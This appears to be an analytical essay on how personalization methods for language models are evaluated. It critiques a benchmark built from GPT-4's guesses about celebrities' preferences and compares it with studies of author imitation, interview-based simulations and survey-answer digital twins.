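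Results on the personal questions are weaker evidence of personalization than results on the divergent questions. When Tang and colleagues gave the shared model another person's description, accuracy hardly changed on personal questions but fell sharply on divergent ones. A wrong description also tended to give better results than no description. The researchers suggest that people's preferences overlap and that the model had learned something from the standard instructions around each prefix.

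They also tried a method that turns up to 16 of a person's pairs into a list of numbers given to the model. It did well on personal questions but poorly on divergent ones. The researchers attribute this to such lists capturing the subject of a sentence better than its stance, so "I like lamp" and "I don't like lamp" end up with similar numbers. This would be a serious weakness in a service meant to personalize advice on contested subjects.

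The number of people in training mattered less when the description was good. With named descriptions, a shared model trained on eight people did almost as well as one trained on about 40. If that held for ordinary users, a company would need good descriptions of its users more than a huge number of users. But the comparison used only the politics and diet groups, where a few opposing positions may cover most disagreements.

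### How many pairs a personal model needed

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that 100 training pairs may be unrealistic for a real user, so they retrained the personal models for Trump and Berry on fractions of the data, three times for each amount. Accuracy rose almost linearly with the number of pairs. Trump's model needed about 60 pairs to beat the baseline (Zephyr without a prefix), while Berry's needed fewer than 20.

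The nearly straight line may reflect the method more than how much there is to learn about Trump or Berry, so it may not show that accuracy keeps rising with a longer record. Each personal model learned from one person's pairs alone, and earlier studies found that this needs far more data than methods that draw on other people's preferences. The shared model, by contrast, reached 64% on new people's divergent questions with four examples.

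Two people are too few to show why Trump's model needed at least three times as many pairs as Berry's. Noisy labels are an unlikely explanation, since human annotators agreed with GPT-4 more often about Trump than about anyone else they judged. A single fact about Berry, her ketogenic diet, may settle many of her preferences, whereas Trump's political views cover a wide range of subjects. The difference may also come from the baseline, which each model had to match after starting from an earlier version of Zephyr without general preference training.

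A similar trend appears in Mindstone's *SynthesizeMe*, a talk about a system that writes a description of a user from the user's preference pairs and puts it in a prompt. The speaker reports a roughly linear improvement of about 0.8% per additional example. If that means percentage points, the trend can't continue for long, because a system that began at 60% would reach 100% after 50 examples.

### What fame adds

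Tang and colleagues expect their findings to apply to people who aren't famous because the inferred descriptions don't depend on the name. Zephyr and GPT-4 received only a few questions and preferred responses, as they would for any user. The researchers treat the name and the named description as upper bounds that wouldn't be available for ordinary people. But they admit that the questions and preferences themselves could be specific to famous people.

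Comparing the prefixes gives a rough estimate of how much the name contributes. The share of the named description's gain that an unnamed description achieves is

(accuracy with unnamed − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with named − accuracy with none)

For GPT-4's descriptions, this gives (61 − 55)/(63 − 55), or 75%, on personal questions and (64 − 52)/(67 − 52), or 80%, on divergent ones. On this reading, only 20% to 25% of the gain depends on knowing who the person is.

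That fraction could overestimate the effect of fame. A named description draws on all the information GPT-4 has about someone, while an unnamed one draws on four examples. A longer record or a completed profile might close the gap for an ordinary user. GPT-4 also wrote both the named descriptions and the labels. If its information about a person is wrong, the same mistake can appear in both and make the named description look more accurate than it is.

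It could also be much too low, because the examples still reflect the person's fame after the name is removed. GPT-4 wrote questions to suit each celebrity's public image, so a few of them can reveal a lot. GPT-4 inferred from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's examples that the person had progressive views, an interest in the Green New Deal and possibly a job in policymaking. It suggested a professional athlete for Serena Williams. Four questions from an ordinary user, perhaps about a spreadsheet, a rash, a train and a birthday present, might reveal far less.

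The labels have the same problem, because whichever prefix the model receives, its score depends on matching GPT-4's prediction of what a celebrity would like. The comparison can therefore estimate how much a name helps when the questions and labels come from a public image, but not what would happen if they came from private tastes.

### Which rankings are likely to transfer

Tang and colleagues trained shared models from four different starting points, so we can check whether a ranking holds for other models before asking whether it holds for other people. The results below are for people absent from training, across both kinds of question.

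| Model | No prefix | Two examples | The model's own description | Named description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 55% | 52% | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52% | 58% | 55% | 61% |
| Ministral 8B | 53% | 56% | 57% | 62% |
| Zephyr 7B | 54% | 59% | 60% | 65% |

Every model did better with some information about the person than with none, and best with the named description. The two smallest models did better with examples than with an inferred description, while the other two did one point worse. Since the ranking of examples and inferred descriptions differs among these small models, there's little reason to expect it to carry over from celebrities to ordinary users. The advantage of having some information about the person is larger and more consistent, so it is more likely to carry over.

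Research that doesn't involve famous people also supports this view. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, language models inferred from ordinary preference data what kind of person might prefer each of two responses. Training on these inferred descriptions improved personalization, including when users later wrote their own descriptions, and it served people with uncommon preferences better than typical alignment methods did. This agrees with the main finding about celebrities, that a model can learn to use written descriptions of people it hasn't seen in training, but it doesn't confirm the finer distinctions between kinds of prefix.

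A ranking by accuracy may also differ from a ranking by response quality. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, question the common assumption that a model that ranks preferences more accurately will also behave in a more personalized way. They point out that training a separate model for every user usually takes too much computation, so a service has to adapt its responses as it generates them. A scoring model that is good at comparing two finished responses could still be poor at scoring a partly written one.

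Tang and colleagues also tested complete responses, using two questions per person. GPT-4, again simulating the famous person, chose the shared model with GPT-4's description over plain Zephyr in 64% of comparisons, and over Zephyr with the same description in its prompt in 58%. It chose Zephyr with the description over plain Zephyr in only 45%. The shared model's advantage therefore wasn't limited to ranking existing responses, though GPT-4's judgments still relied on the same public images.

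Personalizing the shared model also affected its results on general tests of safety, reasoning and factual accuracy. They varied by up to 10% depending on whose description the model received, and reasoning got worse with every description tested. Removing the description brought most results close to the original model's, so a service could leave the description out when a question has nothing to do with personal taste.

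The ranking of prompting below training may depend more on the size of the model than on the fame of the people. *Tailoring AI* (2025), the proceedings of a workshop on personalizing language models, listed the study as a poster in November 2025 under a new title. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* limits the question to small models and notes that larger ones personalize well by prompting. The LUCid results with invented users support this, since stating the relevant fact in the prompt made nearly all of Qwen-3.5-27B's responses suitable. A company using a current large model might therefore find that a good description in the prompt is enough, even though prompting was the least effective method for Zephyr.

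## The view that results on famous people do not carry over

WikiPersonas, the dataset of GPT-4's guesses about what 50 famous people would prefer, could be entirely sound and still be a poor guide to a user with thirty chatbot conversations. There are five reasons to think so, and they distort accuracy in different ways. Tang and colleagues hid the person's name from the model in some tests, but that solves only part of the problem.

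### What the model has already read

A model's training data may include thousands of articles about a famous person, far more information than the horizontal axis of a learning curve shows.

The one-trait formula can show the effect. Suppose the training text is worth m items of the person's record. The share of the variance that the system can explain is then

(n + m) / (n + m + κ)

The table uses invented values, with κ = 30 for both people and m = 60 for the famous one.

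| Items supplied | Ordinary user | Famous person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

Testing on famous people overstates accuracy at every record length and understates how much the record helps. Thirty items add 0.50 to accuracy for the ordinary user but only 0.08 for the famous person. A researcher who tested only famous people might wrongly conclude that new users are easy to serve and that long records are hardly worth collecting.

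Research on factual questions supports the idea that models know much more about subjects that appear often in their training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so the questions about rarer facts were not simply harder.

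The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time leaving out the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that the documents themselves caused the higher accuracy.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) tested models on 14,000 questions and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right and the much larger GPT-3 got only 19%. The correlation between a subject's popularity and a correct answer was about 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 0.4 for GPT-3. The advantage of being famous may therefore grow as models get larger.

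Those models are old, but recent ones also recall more about popular subjects. *Beyond Questions* (2026) divided subjects into three groups by the number of statements about them in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and sampled 200 from each group. Recall is the share of known facts that a model reproduced.

| Model | Recall, least popular | Recall, middle group | Recall, most popular |
|---|---|---|---|
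| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 34% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 37% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9% | 9% | 9% |

The gap between ordinary users and celebrities is probably wider than this, because even the least popular subjects had a Wikidata entry, which most people don't have.

Few researchers can count how often a person appears in a model's training text, because most companies keep that text private. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) uses the 7.4 trillion tokens behind OLMo 3, whose training text is public. Across 400 people, the number of mentions had a correlation of 0.82 with Wikipedia page views. These were the 200 most mentioned and 200 least mentioned people in a larger sample, and choosing from the extremes makes a high correlation easier to obtain. Among the 200 least mentioned, the correlation was 0.003. Page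 views can therefore separate celebrities from obscure people, but they can't show which obscure people appear more often in the training text.

A few names also account for a large share of the mentions in OLMo 2's training text, according to *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), which found that models with 163 million parameters couldn't reliably learn facts about the rest from ordinary text. Having a Wikipedia article probably helps too. In *LMEnt* (2025), a model with 600 million parameters trained on Wikipedia recalled facts from Wikipedia better than two models with a billion parameters and broader training. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, argue that standard evaluations hide models' failures on rare knowledge. A test that includes only famous people leaves out the rare cases altogether.

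All of these studies concern facts or popularity, and someone's birthplace doesn't indicate whether they like bullet points. Prior knowledge should help most where a fact about the person determines the preference, as when a ketogenic diet determines which recipes someone wants. In WikiPersonas, Zephyr became slightly more accurate when given only the person's name, which Tang and colleagues take as a hint that its training data included text about some of these people. A current frontier model was presumably trained on much more text about them and retained much more of it.

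Hiding the name removes this advantage as long as the model can't identify the person. GPT-4 came close to identifying Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez from only four of her examples. Researchers could check for this by asking the model to name each person, then reporting accuracy separately for the people it fails to identify.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* found that on the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 2.7 billion parameters did better when given a retrieved Wikipedia paragraph than GPT-3 did without one. A good record of an ordinary user might make up for missing training text in the same way. On popular subjects, however, the retrieved paragraph sometimes made large models' answers worse. Tests on famous people could therefore understate the value of a record, because the model needs it least for them.

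### A judge that knows only the public image

A model scores well on WikiPersonas if it matches GPT-4's image of the person. Earlier research cited by Tang and colleagues found that GPT-4 guesses someone else's preferences about as well as a human does but is less reliable as a substitute for the person.

Suppose a celebrity's real preferences differ from their public image on 25 of 100 pairs, and GPT-4's labels match the image on every pair. A model that copies the image perfectly scores 100% on those labels, although it is right about the person only 75% of the time. A model that predicts the person perfectly scores 75%. The less accurate model ranks higher because the errors in the labels consistently follow the public image.

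Some of GPT-4's labels seem to follow stereotypes. For the AI professors, the preferred responses tended to be longer than the rejected ones, and the word "expert" appeared much more often in GPT-4's reasons than for other groups. Tang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 assumed professors like detail. Some do, but a busy professor may want only three lines. When labeling for Joe Biden, GPT-4 also rejected a summary of a climate report because the summary sounded confrontational, which is a judgment about how Biden speaks in public.

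A public image can also be out of date. The dataset lists Taylor Swift as single, which the researchers note was no longer true. Bill Clinton's questions tend to be about older topics, probably because the press wrote less about him after his presidency. Knowing more about a person also doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is accurate. In *Beyond Questions*, 69% of GPT-5.4's statements about the least popular subjects were correct, compared with 62% for the most popular.

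GPT-4 wrote the labels and some of the shared model's descriptions. Tang and colleagues argue that the model still had no shortcut to exploit, so its higher accuracy must come from better descriptions. But a description can count as better here just by capturing more of GPT-4's image of the person.

This bias raises the scores of methods that reproduce the public image and lowers the scores of methods that detect where the person differs from it. Hiding the name from the model doesn't help, because the judge still has to know who the person is.

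### People chosen to represent a category

GPT-4 chose most of the 50 people because each is a clear example of a category. In the diet group, Ellen DeGeneres represents veganism, Gwyneth Paltrow gluten-free food and Megan Fox the paleo diet. In the politics group, Bernie Sanders represents liberals and Rand Paul libertarians. Few ordinary people fit a category so neatly. Someone might eat vegan food on weekdays, vote conservative and have no settled view on most political questions.

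The dataset's construction makes the categories even easier to detect. For the divergent questions, Zephyr received the group's categories and wrote responses to suit them. The researchers deleted phrases that named the audience, such as "For our liberal audience", but kept the content written to suit that audience.

A system that works out which of the five categories a person belongs to can therefore predict many of their choices. Three choices between two options could be enough to identify the category, since log₂ 5 is about 2.3. This raises accuracy and makes the learning curve flatten early, as it does for simulated users who differ in only a few ways. Hiding the name has no effect on this bias, because a taste for vegan recipes is just as visible in an anonymous person's record.

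The categories matter less for some groups than for others. GPT-4 picked one of four responses for each person, so spreading five people's choices as evenly as possible would give each winning response 1.25 supporters on average. The average was 1.50 in the profession group and 2.00 in the family group, where Prince Harry represents married people without children and Jeff Bezos represents divorced people. The religion group had the least agreement. Being divorced apparently affected GPT-4's predictions of what someone would want much less than being a Buddhist did. The bias should also be weaker for personal questions, because Zephyr could use any categories when it wrote the responses.

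The dataset can't show how well a model handles mixed views. Only Barack Obama, Elon Musk and Oprah Winfrey belong to more than one group, and Obama's three are adult, male and married with children. Everyone else's divergent questions concern a single topic, so a model never has to combine, say, someone's politics with their religion.

### An older, wealthier sample

The median age in WikiPersonas is 57, and everyone in it is wealthy or moderately wealthy. Tang and colleagues also checked which attributes most people in each group share.

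| Attribute | Groups in which most people have it (out of 11) |
|---|---|
| Lives in the US | 11 |
| Wealthy | 10 |
| Heterosexual | 9 |
| Born in the US | 8 |
| White | 8 |
| Male | 7 |
| Married | 6 |

The AI professors are the exception on wealth, as most of them have moderate wealth. Everyone in the diet group is a wealthy woman who lives in California and has no qualification beyond high school. The researchers say they didn't intend this and attribute it to GPT-4's selection, which articles about Hollywood diets may have influenced.

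Tang and colleagues tested prompting and personal models in the two most lopsided groups, diet and politics. The evidence on record length is the narrowest in the study, because the two people with learning curves, Donald Trump and Halle Berry, also come from these groups.

This could bias accuracy in either direction. If the people are alike, a shared model trained on some of them should predict the others more accurately, and it would probably do worse for a 25-year-old renter in Lagos. But similar people are harder to tell apart, which could lower accuracy on the questions where they differ. Hiding the names would not remove these biases. Surveys usually correct for underrepresented people by giving them more weight, but that would not work here because the sample contains no poor people.

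Studies of people who aren't famous are often unrepresentative too. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 studies that used synthetic personas, which are invented or reconstructed user profiles. Only 35% discussed whether the personas were representative, and 43% aimed at a general population without specifying who was in it. Only five studies mentioned economic status. However, researchers who study ordinary people can correct the imbalance by recruiting different participants, which is harder with celebrities because hardly any of them are poor.

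### Public statements and private preferences

A judge who held no stereotypes and had read everything a celebrity ever said might still not know what that person wants from an assistant, because people make public statements for an audience. A senator who campaigns against a tax may privately want a neutral explanation of it, and an actor who promotes a diet may ask for a recipe that breaks it.

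Most interviews also leave out preferences that matter when using a chatbot, such as whether the person likes headings, how much uncertainty they will tolerate in an answer, or whether they mind follow-up questions. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method varies the content of the responses and leaves the style mostly unchanged, so WikiPersonas couldn't test such preferences even if interviews covered them.

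This problem doesn't change the benchmark score, because the labels are also based on public information. But the score probably overstates how satisfied the real person would be. Removing the person's name doesn't fix this, because the statements are still public ones and may not match private preferences. For ordinary users, the error could conceivably go the other way. If much of what they care about is length and format, a few choices might reveal those preferences faster than they would reveal someone's politics.

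Tang and colleagues suggest that future research address this by asking the famous people themselves. That would be difficult with 50 celebrities, one of whom, Queen Elizabeth II, had died before the study. But researchers have done something similar with one philosopher.

### Imitating Daniel Dennett

Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles (about 3 million tokens) by Daniel Dennett, who was known for his writing on consciousness and free will. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and collected four of the model's answers to each without selecting the best ones. They then asked 425 people to pick Dennett's answer out of the five.

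| Participants | Picked Dennett's answer |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 20% |
| Ordinary participants | about 20% |
| Readers of a philosophy blog | 48% |
| Experts on Dennett's work | 51% |

The 25 experts picked Dennett's own answer 51% of the time, while the researchers had expected 80%. On two of the ten questions, the most popular choice was one of the model's answers. Still, the experts could often tell the difference. They chose each of the four imitations about 12% of the time on average, roughly a quarter as often as Dennett's answer.

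Dennett wrote the real answers himself, so this test doesn't depend on anyone's guess about what he would say. But it measures whether a text can pass as his, not whether a model can predict his opinions. A model could imitate his examples and jokes while defending a position he rejected. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* warns that the model doesn't reliably represent his views, and that it is unknown whether the result would hold for other people. GPT-3's original training data probably included text about Dennett, so the result doesn't show how much the 3 million tokens of fine-tuning added.

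### Imitating everyday authors

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could imitate people who had left much less text. They used emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron, news articles by 50 journalists, and posts by 100 Reddit users and 100 bloggers. Six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, received five randomly chosen texts by an author and a summary of a sixth, and had to write the sixth as that author would.

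To score the results, the researchers trained classifiers to recognize each author's writing. The table shows how often the right author was among a classifier's five best guesses for texts Gemini wrote. In the last column, the population model is the result without samples, and the ceiling is the result for the author's own writing.

| Kind of text | No samples | Five samples | Author's own writing | Share of the attainable gain |
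|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 87.7% | 92.2% | 94.9% | 62% |
| Emails | 28.9% | 59.6% | 79.8% | 60% |
| Reddit posts | 19.1% | 35.6% | 89.7% | 23% |
| Blog posts | 19.6% | 44.3% | 95.5% | 33% |

The high scores for news are mostly due to the subject matter. Journalists tend to cover distinct topics, so the summary alone was often enough to identify the author. Five samples helped a good deal with emails, but much less with the informal writing in which people's styles vary most.

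A second test checked whether the imitation and the original appeared to have the same author. Gemini's imitations passed for 96% of emails and 21% of blog posts. For emails, 86% passed even when Gemini had seen no samples, so the samples raised the pass rate by only 10 percentage points.

GPTZero, a program that detects AI-written text, classed at least 99% of the authors' own texts as human. It classed 17% of GPT-4o's imitation emails as human, and below 1% for every other kind of text GPT-4o imitated. For Gemini's imitations, the range was 19% to 54%, though Wang and colleagues suspect that GPTZero may be especially good at detecting text from OpenAI's models.

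Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made little difference. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text gave worse results, at least with the classifiers that guessed the author. The classifiers' success rate with emails fell from 69% to 36% across three models. Wang and colleagues think that texts on one topic show too little of an author's range.

### Why the two experiments are hard to compare

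The two experiments fit the claim that models can imitate a famous philosopher but not an ordinary blogger. Wang and colleagues also contrast everyday authors with public figures, who they say are easier to model because of their large presence online. But the experiments differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap is due to fame.

The most obvious difference is the amount of text. Dennett's record was roughly a thousand times as long as five emails or blog posts. The researchers also fine-tuned the model on his record, while the everyday authors' texts only went into a prompt. A blogger who had published 15 books might be as easy to imitate as Dennett.

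The tasks also measured different things. Dennett's model had to produce the content of its answers, whereas the everyday authors' models were given a summary and had to supply only the style. Experts chose among five answers to each philosophical question, while a classifier chose among 50 to 150 authors for each of the other texts, so the experts' success rate of 51% and the classifier's 36% can't be compared directly. A lower rate also means a better imitation for Dennett's model but a worse one for Gemini.

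The models may also have read some of the everyday authors' texts in training, since all four collections are public and date from 2017 or earlier. If so, the low scores for blogs and Reddit posts look even worse. A fairer test would give the same model five posts each by well-known and little-known bloggers and ask it to imitate posts they wrote after its training ended.

### When famous people can set an upper bound

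Even if results on famous people do not carry over to others, they might show the most that a method could achieve for anyone else, provided that famous people are easier to predict. If a method gained only two points with celebrities, for example, a company would have little reason to expect ten with its customers.

Accuracy on famous people sets an upper limit for other people only if the model, the method, the kind of item and the record length are the same. A limit found for Zephyr doesn't apply to a frontier model, and a limit found with four examples doesn't apply to a user who has answered 500 survey questions. The effects of fame must also raise accuracy overall. Prior knowledge and clear categories raise it, but the skewed sample could raise or lower it.

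The labels also have to be equally reliable for both groups, and WikiPersonas does not meet this condition. Errors in GPT-4's labels lower the score of a good method, so the score could be higher for ordinary users who label their own preferences consistently. Response filtering also removed the pairs that are easiest for a population model to predict. The WikiPersonas accuracy figures are therefore not an upper bound on accuracy for ordinary users. With better labels, the gain over a population model would be a more reasonable candidate for an upper bound.

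The bound on record length runs in the opposite direction. In the invented example at the start of this section, the famous person needs 30 items to reach 0.75 and the ordinary user needs 90. If a famous person and an ordinary user differ only in what the model has already read about them, the ordinary user needs at least as many items as the famous person.

If a method can't predict people whom the model has read about and who fit clear categories, it will probably not do better with unknown people whose views are mixed. But this follows only if the test conditions favored the method. Zephyr's poor results with prompting may only reflect its size. The personal models' failure on other people's divergent questions is also weak evidence. GPT-4 chose the politicians for their opposing views, so using one politician's model to predict another was probably harder than it would be with two ordinary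 people.

The Dennett experiment supports a narrow inference of this kind. Even after GPT-3 was fine-tuned on 3 million tokens of his writing, experts could tell its answers from his at a rate better than chance. The same method would be unlikely to produce a convincing copy of an ordinary person's philosophical views from five emails. It might still fool that person's colleagues, who haven't studied the person's writing as the experts had studied Dennett's.

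## Whether the accuracy comes from the person or from the average

In Wang and colleagues' test of imitation emails, 86% passed as the real author's even when Gemini had read none of that author's emails. Many work emails are alike, so a model that can write a typical one will often match a particular person's. A population model can likewise predict many of a person's opinions and preferences without any information about that person.

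A learning curve can mislead in the same way. Suppose a model predicts how many stars a reviewer gives, and without a record it always guesses three. Its accuracy jumps once it sees a few of the reviewer's past ratings, because they show that most products on the site get four or five. Anyone else's ratings could have produced the same jump, so it doesn't show that the model has learned this reviewer's tastes.

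Researchers can check for this by giving the model another person's record of the same length. The gain from a record then splits into a general part and a personal part:

own − none = (other − none) + (own − other)

If accuracy is 50% with no record, 58% with another person's record and 62% with the person's own, the person's own record seems to add 12 points. But only 4 of those points depend on whose record it is.

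### Controls for the average

The result of such a swap depends on whose record is used. A record from someone with similar tastes still gives the model a lot of correct information about the person, so the personal part looks too small. If the other person has opposite tastes, their record may push the model towards wrong answers and make the personal part look too large. Testing both gives a range for the size of the personal part.

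Another control is to predict the most common answer to each question. A language model can be less accurate than this control for reasons unrelated to the person, because the most common answer comes from asking people that exact question, and the model may never have had access to the results. It therefore helps to also compare the model's accuracy with and without the person's record.

Researchers can also give the model only demographic facts, such as age, gender and political party, to test whether the rest of the record makes it more accurate than a stereotype would.

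Finally, they can score people far from the average separately. Suppose the record gets a weight, w, of 0.25 in the one-trait formula, and one unit is the standard deviation of the trait across the population. For someone d units from the average, the expected squared error is

(1 − w)²·d² + w·(1 − w)

| Distance from the average | Error of a population model | Error with the record |
|---|---|---|
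| 0 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.44 |
| Mean over everyone | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Using the record makes the prediction slightly worse for someone exactly average, because noise pulls it away from the right answer. For someone two units from the average, it reduces the error by 1.56, about six times the mean improvement. A model that uses the record should therefore improve predictions most for people far from the average.

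The predictions in this example vary only half as much as people do, even though they are based on the best possible use of the record. A narrow range of predictions may therefore result from weak evidence about each person, and it doesn't prove that the model failed to use that evidence.

### Interviews with 1,052 Americans

Park and colleagues used several of these controls in their interview study. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 different kinds of information about each participant and asked it to answer 150 General Social Survey questions as that person. When the information included survey answers, they left out the answers the model had to predict. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy figures and the participants' self-consistency of 79.5%.

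| Information about the person | Accuracy | Normalized accuracy | Share of the attainable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the sample's most common answer) | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 0.75 | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |

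Predictions from demographics were only one point more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer, so their normalized accuracy of 0.76 makes demographics look more useful than they were. Predictions from the interview were ten points more accurate than the most common answer, which closed half of the gap between it and the participants' own consistency.

An earlier version of the study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, used GPT-4o and reported normalized accuracies of 0.83 for the interview, 0.86 for the interview with survey answers and 0.74 for demographics. The newer model raised all three figures, but the interview's lead over demographics changed little, from 0.09 to 0.11.

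The strongest evidence that the interviews added information specific to each person comes from a separate experiment with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. Park and colleagues fine-tuned it on other participants' answers to the same questions, so it could learn how people usually answer each one. The fine-tuned model got 62.2% right with demographics and 75.2% with interviews and survey answers. Both versions could learn the same averages, so the 13-point difference must come from the richer records.

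For 200 participants, the researchers compared each simulation with a generic one that had no information about the person. The demographic simulation gave the same answer as the generic one 75% of the time and the same answer as the real person 61% of the time. The simulation given the interview and survey answers matched the generic one 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time.

Some of this accuracy involves little insight into anyone's tastes. The interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, if a participant mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work. This is real information about the person, but a life story will rarely show a chatbot whether someone likes bullet points.

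The combined and fine-tuned simulations weren't preregistered. Three of the researchers have cofounded a company that develops such simulations, though they designed the study and collected the data before that.

### Personality tests and games with real money

Park and colleagues also predicted scores on the Big Five personality traits, with similar results. On a scale from 1 to 5, simulations based on demographics missed by 0.65 points on average, the same as predicting the sample's mean for everyone. Adding interviews and survey answers together reduced the error to 0.47. Participants who took the test again differed from their earlier scores by 0.30, so the interviews and survey answers achieved about half of the possible reduction from 0.65 to 0.30.

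The correlations for the same predictions look much better, at 0.73 even for the demographic simulations and 0.86 for the combined ones. Age, gender and race can hardly distinguish people's personalities that well, so the researchers probably calculated the correlation across the five traits within each person. A model could then score well by giving everyone the same typical profile, for instance one that is more agreeable than neurotic. Only a correlation across people, calculated separately for each trait, rules this out.

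Participants also played five economic games for real money, including one in which they decided how much of a sum to share with a stranger. The table shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Predictor | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.39 |
| The sample's mean for everyone | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 0.27 |
| Interview | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| Fine-tuned on interviews and survey answers | 0.24 |
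| The same person, asked again | 0.21 |

No kind of record helped Claude predict what people did with their money. The fine-tuned model seems to have been the most accurate, but it gave nearly everyone the same answer. A constant guess can beat the mean on this measure because the median gives the smallest average absolute error.

Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how those values affect their behavior when they have something to gain or lose.

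### How much of the interview the model needed

When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining 20%, equivalent to about 24 minutes of conversation or 1,300 words, provided 77% of the full interview's gain over predicting the most common answer. Demographics alone added very little, so the average can't explain this early rise in accuracy.

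If the gain follows n/(n + κ), the two points imply that κ is about ten minutes and that no interview, however long, would give more than about 70% accuracy. Two points are too few to confirm that the gain follows this curve. But combining the interview with survey answers gave 72.8% accuracy, so a different kind of information probably helped more than a longer interview would have.

The shortened transcripts still sampled the whole conversation, from childhood to views on current issues. The first 24 minutes alone might have been less useful, because they could have covered little beyond the participant's early life. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries had a smaller effect than cutting them, and accuracy was 68.7%. The model therefore relied mainly on what people said rather than how they said it.

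### Five hundred answers and new experiments

Twin-2K-500 provides a longer record for each person than most studies. Its 2,058 participants answered questions about their personality, thinking skills, finances and social preferences, and said whether they would buy various products. Digital twins built from these answers had an accuracy of about 0.72 on held-out questions, which is 0.88 of the participants' consistency with their own earlier answers.

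*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* tested the twins in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) summarize the results in *Synthetic Personalities*.

| What the twin received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random answers instead of a twin | 62.9% |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% |
| The full record | 74.8% |

With a person's full record, the model did 11.9 points better than random answers, but it did 10.5 points better without knowing anything about the person. Demographics added 1.2 points, and the person's hundreds of other answers added another 0.2, which was not statistically significant.

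Across people, the twins' answers had an average correlation of 0.197 with the real ones. The twins' answers therefore reflected some individual differences, but that correlation corresponds to only about 4% of the variance in people's answers. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

These results are hard to reconcile with the interview study, in which a rich record raised accuracy nine points above what demographics achieved. The choice of language model is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, since interviews outperformed demographics by a similar margin with GPT-4o. The scoring probably matters more, because partial credit leaves less room for a personal record to improve the score.

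How closely the record matches the questions may matter even more. The interviews covered people's work, families and views on society, and the General Social Survey covers much the same topics. The 19 studies, however, put the twins in new situations. Even a large number of answers to a personality test may do little to predict how a person would react to a particular experiment.

### Questions from the same survey

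Kinzinger and Hartmann's own experiment supports this explanation. They built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households for 41 years. Its 2023 wave alone has more than 900 questions and answers per person. The researchers held out 183 questions and asked three open models to predict the answers.

Gemma 4 had the best accuracy, 78.8%, and Qwen 3 had the best correlation across people, 0.590. The accuracy again includes partial credit, so much of it could come from predicting typical answers. The correlation is three times as high as in the 19 studies and can't come from giving everyone the same answer. Answers about employment, family and household equipment probably predict one another well. Some of the correlation may still reflect demographics, since age alone is a fairly good predictor of whether a person works.

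Changes in the method also affected the two measures differently. Having the models reason before answering raised the correlation, which reflects how well they tell people apart, but didn't change the accuracy. With the full record, all three models were more accurate when shown the raw questions and answers than when shown a written description of the person.

Accuracy and correlation both rose as the models received more of the record, but more slowly after the first 75%. Kinzinger and Hartmann ranked the questions by how much people's answers varied. If the most varied questions came first, the last quarter would contain those that nearly everyone answers alike, which could add little about an individual. The slowdown would then be partly due to the order of the questions, and we couldn't infer from it how another hundred varied questions would have affected accuracy and correlation.

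### Predicting what people would buy

Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, asked whether a few relevant answers could replace the whole Twin-2K-500 record. In each of 40 questions, participants saw a product with its price, such as fruit juice for $9.43, and said whether they would buy it. They answered these questions in two separate waves of the survey and gave the same answer 85% of the time.

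A language model read some of the product questions and proposed six traits that might affect the answers. For each trait, the system found the relevant answers in a person's record and checked whether they improved predictions for 20 people and 20 products. It kept two traits, reluctance to spend and a preference for unusual brands, which together relied on only seven survey answers. It then wrote a rule for using them, under which, for example, someone who avoids mainstream brands should be less likely to buy a supermarket's own chicken wings.

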